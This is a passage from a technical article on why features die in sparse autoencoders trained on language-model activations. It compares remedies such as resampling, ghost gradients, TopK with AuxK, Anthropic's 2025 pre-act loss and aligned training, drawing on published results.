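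SparseAdam addresses a cause of feature death that could grow with dictionary size. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by a running estimate of their typical size. When a feature fires after a long inactive period, these outdated averages can produce a disproportionately large update, which Wang and colleagues suggest may stop the feature from ever firing again. With the Adam settings in Anthropic's recipe, a single gradient after several thousand inactive steps moves a weight by about 32 times the learning rate in total, about as far as 32 steps with a constant gradient would move it. In batches of 4,096 tokens, a feature with a density of $10^{-5}$ fires about once every 24 steps, and one with a density of $10^{-7}$ about once every 2,400. Larger dictionaries have more features that fire this rarely, so they should be more vulnerable to these oversized updates.

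Low effective rank is a weaker explanation for the Sonnet results. It is a property of the activations, so it was the same for all three SAEs. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has a high effective rank, and Active Subspace Initialization brought only small gains there. A middle layer and a later layer of that stream both have an effective rank of about 3,634, but with the largest dictionary and 32 features firing per token, 61% of features died in the middle layer and only 1.35% in the later one. Wang and colleagues describe the link between rank and dead features as a strong correlation whose mechanism is unresolved.

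### What remains untested on Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues did not test any of these causes on Sonnet. Measuring $\gamma$ and the effective rank would require only a sample of the model's activations. The causes that depend on dictionary size are harder to separate, because enlarging the dictionary increases the initial overshoot, adds rarer features and, under the compute-optimal rule, reduces the data per feature.

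Counting dead features throughout training would help show why they died. If most of the 22 million died in the first few thousand steps, while the L1 penalty was still close to zero, the initial overshoot would be the most likely cause. If the number kept rising steadily after that, it would suggest that the penalty or the optimizer was responsible. Training a second SAE with 34 million features on several times as much data would show whether the first was trained on too little.

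## Training methods that keep features alive

Anthropic published two remedies for dead features, resampling in October 2023 and ghost gradients in January 2024, before the Sonnet study appeared in May 2024. By April 2024, its training recipe used neither. OpenAI published a different approach in June 2024, and researchers were still proposing and testing methods in 2026.

### Resampling

A feature that isn't firing gets no gradient, so Bricken and colleagues gave such features new weights. In a training run of 1 million steps, they checked at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million inputs. They then measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs and drew one input for each dead feature, with probability proportional to the square of the input's loss.

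The researchers scaled the drawn input to length one and used it as the feature's new decoder direction. They set the encoder weights to the same direction, at a fifth of the average length among alive features, and reset the bias to zero. They also cleared the optimizer's running averages for these weights. Because its encoder weights are so short, a reset feature fires weakly at first and does little damage to the reconstruction of other inputs.

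The method adds little computation, since the four checks increase the number of inputs the SAE processes by well under 0.1%. Bricken and colleagues reported that it lowered the total loss and produced more features that were likely to be interpretable. They suggested that each reset gives the network another chance to find a promising direction. Their evidence is informal, since they introduced their training changes at different times and did not rigorously test each one on its own.

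Resampling misses useless features that fire very rarely. In one of the 2023 SAEs, these clustered around a density of $10^{-7}$, which means they fired about ten times in 100 million inputs and so did not count as dead. Features that die after step 100,000 get no reset, even though 90% of the run remains. More features also tended to die with a high learning rate, small batches, repetitive data or very long training.

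### Ghost gradients

By January 2024, Anthropic had found that larger SAEs have a higher share of dead features, and that very large ones can easily lose more than half of their features even with resampling. Four months later, the largest Sonnet SAE fit this pattern, with 65% of its features dead.

Ghost gradients replace the occasional reset with a continuous training signal. The method treats a feature as dead once it has gone 2 million tokens without firing. On each input, the SAE first makes its normal reconstruction, which leaves an error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. A second pass then uses only the dead features, with an exponential in place of the ReLU:

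$$\mathbf{g} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{dead}} \mathbf{W}^{dec}_{\cdot,i}\, \exp(z_i(\mathbf{x}))$$

The exponential and its slope are both positive everywhere. At a pre-activation of −0.3 each equals 0.74, while the ReLU gives zero for both. The next step shrinks or stretches $\mathbf{g}$ to half the length of the error, and the extra loss measures how badly the result matches that error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ghost} = c\,\lVert \mathbf{e} - s\,\mathbf{g} \rVert_2^2, \qquad s = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert_2}{2\lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert_2}$$

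The factor $c$ makes this term as large as the ordinary reconstruction loss. Training treats $s$ and $c$ as constants when it computes gradients. The dead features' combined output is always shorter than the error, so the features can usually match the error better by increasing their activations. With an exponential activation, they can only do this by raising their pre-activations, which moves them towards firing in directions the SAE currently reconstructs badly.

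Anthropic found that SAEs trained with ghost gradients had very few dead features, often none, and performed at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of alive features. Ghost gradients require a second pass, which roughly doubles the compute. If half the features would otherwise die, an SAE half the size trained with ghost gradients has as many alive features and uses about the same compute. If more than half would die, using ghost gradients takes less compute.

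The 2-million-token threshold is short for a large dictionary, though. If a feature has a density of $8.5 \times 10^{-8}$, the edge of coverage in the largest Sonnet SAE, and its firings are independent, the method would classify it as dead about 84% of the time, even if the feature worked perfectly. The method would then keep pulling the feature towards other inputs.

Anthropic soon became less confident in ghost gradients. In February 2024, it reported a bug that had marked every feature as dead for the first steps of training, so all of them received the extra loss. Training without the bug gave a worse loss, which suggests that some of the method's benefit did not come from reviving dead features. Ghost gradients greatly improved results on one-layer models but made little difference in first experiments on larger ones. In March, Anthropic wrote that bug fixes and other changes had made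 several of its earlier improvements unnecessary. Notices on the January and February posts refer readers to the March post for its changed view of ghost gradients.

In April, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind independently replicated ghost gradients and found that they did worse than resampling. The team made them competitive by multiplying the extra loss by the proportion of dead features. In Anthropic's version, the extra loss is as large with ten dead features as with ten thousand, so a few dead features can have an outsized influence on training. Even with the correction, the team saw no compelling reason to switch and kept resampling as its default.

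### TopK, AuxK and tied initialization

In place of an L1 penalty, Gao and colleagues used TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}^{pre})\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{dec}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{pre}$$

The main loss is then just the squared reconstruction error. This removes the pressure that shrinks every activation towards zero, and it lets the researcher choose the number of firing features directly. Features can still die under TopK because those that never make the top $k$ get no gradient.

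Dead features get their signal from a separate loss, AuxK. It resembles ghost gradients in that dead features try to reconstruct the error $\mathbf{e}$ that the rest of the SAE leaves behind, but only the $k_{aux}$ dead features with the largest pre-activations take part. If $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is their reconstruction, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}} \rVert_2^2$$

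AuxK counts a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. It selects only among dead features, so a feature too weak for the main top $k$ can still be selected and receive a gradient. Typical settings are $k_{aux} = 512$ and $\alpha = 1/32$, and the results were not very sensitive to either. AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute because it reuses the main pass's pre-activations, which are the compute-intensive part.

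The other technique, tied initialization, was already part of Anthropic's April training method. Gao and colleagues presented it independently and found that it also substantially reduced reconstruction error.

In a test on GPT-2 small, SAEs with 2 million features and $k = 32$ lost up to 90% of their features when trained with TopK but without AuxK or tied initialization. With either or both of these methods, the number of dead features rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. The researchers attribute the improvement mostly to the combination of the two. The same method left only 7% of features dead in a 16-million-feature SAE trained on GPT-4.

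The ReLU SAEs that OpenAI trained for comparison also had few dead features, generally no more than the TopK ones. On GPT-2, OpenAI resampled dead features four times during training. On GPT-4, it instead raised the L1 penalty gradually and included decoder length in it, as in Anthropic's April recipe. An L1 penalty therefore doesn't have to cause mass feature death, and OpenAI's low figure isn't evidence that TopK itself keeps features alive.

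### Why 7% and 65% are not a controlled comparison

Both companies used the same 10-million-token test, but almost everything else about the two largest SAEs differed:

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the residual stream | halfway through the model | five-sixths of the way through |
| Dictionary size | 34 million | 16 million |
| What limits firing | L1 penalty | TopK |
| Shared bias on the input | none | yes, starting near the center of the data |
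| Batch size | up to 4,096 tokens in the default recipe | 131,072 tokens in most experiments |
| Training data | about 0.8 billion tokens in the default recipe, possibly more | 40 billion tokens |
| Extra loss for dead features | none | AuxK |
| Dead share | 65% | 7% |

The amount of training data may matter as much as AuxK. OpenAI trained its SAE on about 2,500 tokens per feature. If Anthropic used its default training length for the largest Sonnet SAE, it trained that one on about 24 tokens per feature, a hundred times fewer. The layer could also account for some of the gap in dead features, since far fewer features died in a later layer of Llama 3.1 8B than in a middle one. To isolate the effect of AuxK, someone would have to train SAEs of the same size on the same layer and data, with and without it, as OpenAI did on GPT-2.

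### Anthropic's recipe of January 2025

Eight months after the Sonnet study, Anthropic published a new recipe with two measures aimed at dead features. Its SAEs use JumpReLU, which passes a pre-activation on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$ that each feature learns, and otherwise outputs zero. The first measure is a small charge on features that do not fire:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\theta_i - z_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\lVert \mathbf{W}^{dec}_{\cdot,i} \rVert_2, \qquad \lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

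Anthropic's post prints the feature's output $f_i$ where this formula has the pre-activation $z_i$, but it calls the term "pre-act loss", which suggests that $z_i$ was intended. On that reading, every token gives a silent feature's bias an upward gradient, which is the same size at a pre-activation of −0.3 as at −300. Ghost gradients and AuxK train dead features to reconstruct the SAE's error. The pre-act loss doesn't use the error and only raises features' pre-activations until they fire, after which the ordinary loss can train them. Its coefficient is tiny because even a healthy feature is silent on nearly every token, so the penalty applies almost all the time.

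The second measure is to set the biases before training. Anthropic runs a sample of data through the untrained SAE and gives each feature the bias at which it fires on a fraction $10{,}000/F$ of inputs, where $F$ is the dictionary size. About 10,000 features then fire on each input, regardless of dictionary size. With 34 million features, each would fire about ten times in the recipe's first batch of 32,768 inputs, so every feature should get a gradient from the start.

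Under the April 2024 recipe, with all biases at zero, about 17 million features would fire on each token in a dictionary of that size. The new recipe also scales down the starting encoder weights as the dictionary grows. Together these changes should stop the initial overshoot from increasing with dictionary size. The individual biases also help with constant offsets. A feature that points away from the average activation starts with a higher bias, which Simon and colleagues note implicitly accounts for the mean.

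In another change, the sparsity penalty now rises over all of training instead of only the first 5%, which gives features more time to reach a useful direction.

Anthropic called the pre-act loss "extremely helpful in reducing dead features" and said it considered the starting biases important. But it had not extensively tested the parts of the recipe separately, and it did not report what share of features were dead when using it. The post doesn't show how many features would have died in a 34-million-feature SAE trained on Sonnet with this recipe.

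### Aligned training

Tied initialization lines up each feature's encoder and decoder only at the start. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, keep the two linked throughout by requiring, for every feature,

$$\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{W}^{dec}_{\cdot,i} = 1$$

If an input is exactly 3 times a feature's decoder direction, the encoder gives 3 before the bias, which is the value needed to rebuild the input. In ordinary SAEs, this product is close to 1 for many features but close to 0 for many others, and the second group tends to be harder to interpret. To enforce the constraint, the method trains a free vector $\mathbf{A}_i$ for each feature and adds whatever multiple of the decoder direction brings the product to 1:

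$$\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i,\cdot} = \mathbf{A}_i + \frac{1 - \mathbf{A}_i \cdot \mathbf{W}^{dec}_{\cdot,i}}{\lVert \mathbf{W}^{dec}_{\cdot,i} \rVert_2^2}\,\mathbf{W}^{dec}_{\cdot,i}$$

Aligned training adds no extra loss and no new setting to tune. The researchers trained SAEs on two small open language models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. With 4,096 features, about 20% died in standard ReLU SAEs and almost none in aligned ones. The standard SAEs already used a gradually rising sparsity penalty that included decoder length, as in Anthropic's April 2024 recipe. Aligned training also reduced feature death in TopK SAEs with 65,536 features, and when the researchers increased the training data from 50 million to 500 million tokens. Forcing the encoder and decoder weights to be identical also reduced feature death but made reconstruction worse, while aligned training generally improved it.

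Brzozowski and Chung argue that the constraint prevents features from falling silent. It stops a feature from being silenced by its encoder turning away from its decoder, but it leaves the bias free. A feature with a low enough bias would still be silent on every token and get no gradient, so the constraint alone can't guarantee that features stay active. Their largest dictionary was also 512 times smaller than Sonnet's largest, and they leave open whether the benefits persist on larger models.

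### AuxK on Gemini embeddings

A test from November 2026 shows what AuxK adds when tied initialization is already in place. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained TopK SAEs to make medical search easier to interpret. Their inputs were embeddings from a Google Gemini model, each a single vector that represents a whole query or passage. The SAEs had 9,216 features, and a feature counted as dead if it fired on none of the training texts:

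| Features firing per text | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.44% | 0.41% |
| 128 | 14.06% | 2.00% |

These are averages of three runs, and the figures with AuxK are uncertain, but the drop is far larger than the variation between runs.

The revived features did not improve the search results. Quality stayed about the same on the medical collection used for training. On five other collections, it fell in three of ten comparisons and stayed level in the rest. The largest drop was from 39.57 to 33.12 on a 100-point score for the relevance of the first ten results. Bouchacourt and Brison therefore kept the SAEs without AuxK for their main results. They trained their SAEs to match queries to relevant passages as well as to reconstruct activations, so the outcome may differ for SAEs trained only on reconstruction.

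### Where AuxK fails

AuxK works less well on activations with a large constant offset. Simon and colleagues point out that the auxiliary loss applies a ReLU to the dead features before they reconstruct the error. The loss therefore gives a gradient to a feature whose pre-activation is positive but too small to reach the top $k$, and no gradient to a feature whose pre-activation is always negative.

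In their synthetic experiments, AuxK helped mainly by preventing features from falling below zero early in training. This made a large difference at moderate offsets, with $\gamma$ between 10 and 20. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, most of the permanently negative features had been negative from the start, and AuxK had little effect on them. On the protein model ESM3, AuxK reduced the share of dead features from about 75% to about 25%, while subtracting the average activation kept it near zero. In the worst of the real models they tested, more than 75% of features stayed dead despite AuxK.

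The ReLU in AuxK's loss would also make the method useless for the Sonnet SAEs in their original form. Those SAEs don't use TopK, so every dead feature in them had a pre-activation of zero or below on all the test tokens. To use AuxK, Anthropic would have had to remove the ReLU from the auxiliary loss or switch to TopK. Ghost gradients can reach such features because they use an exponential, and resampling and the pre-act loss can reach them too.
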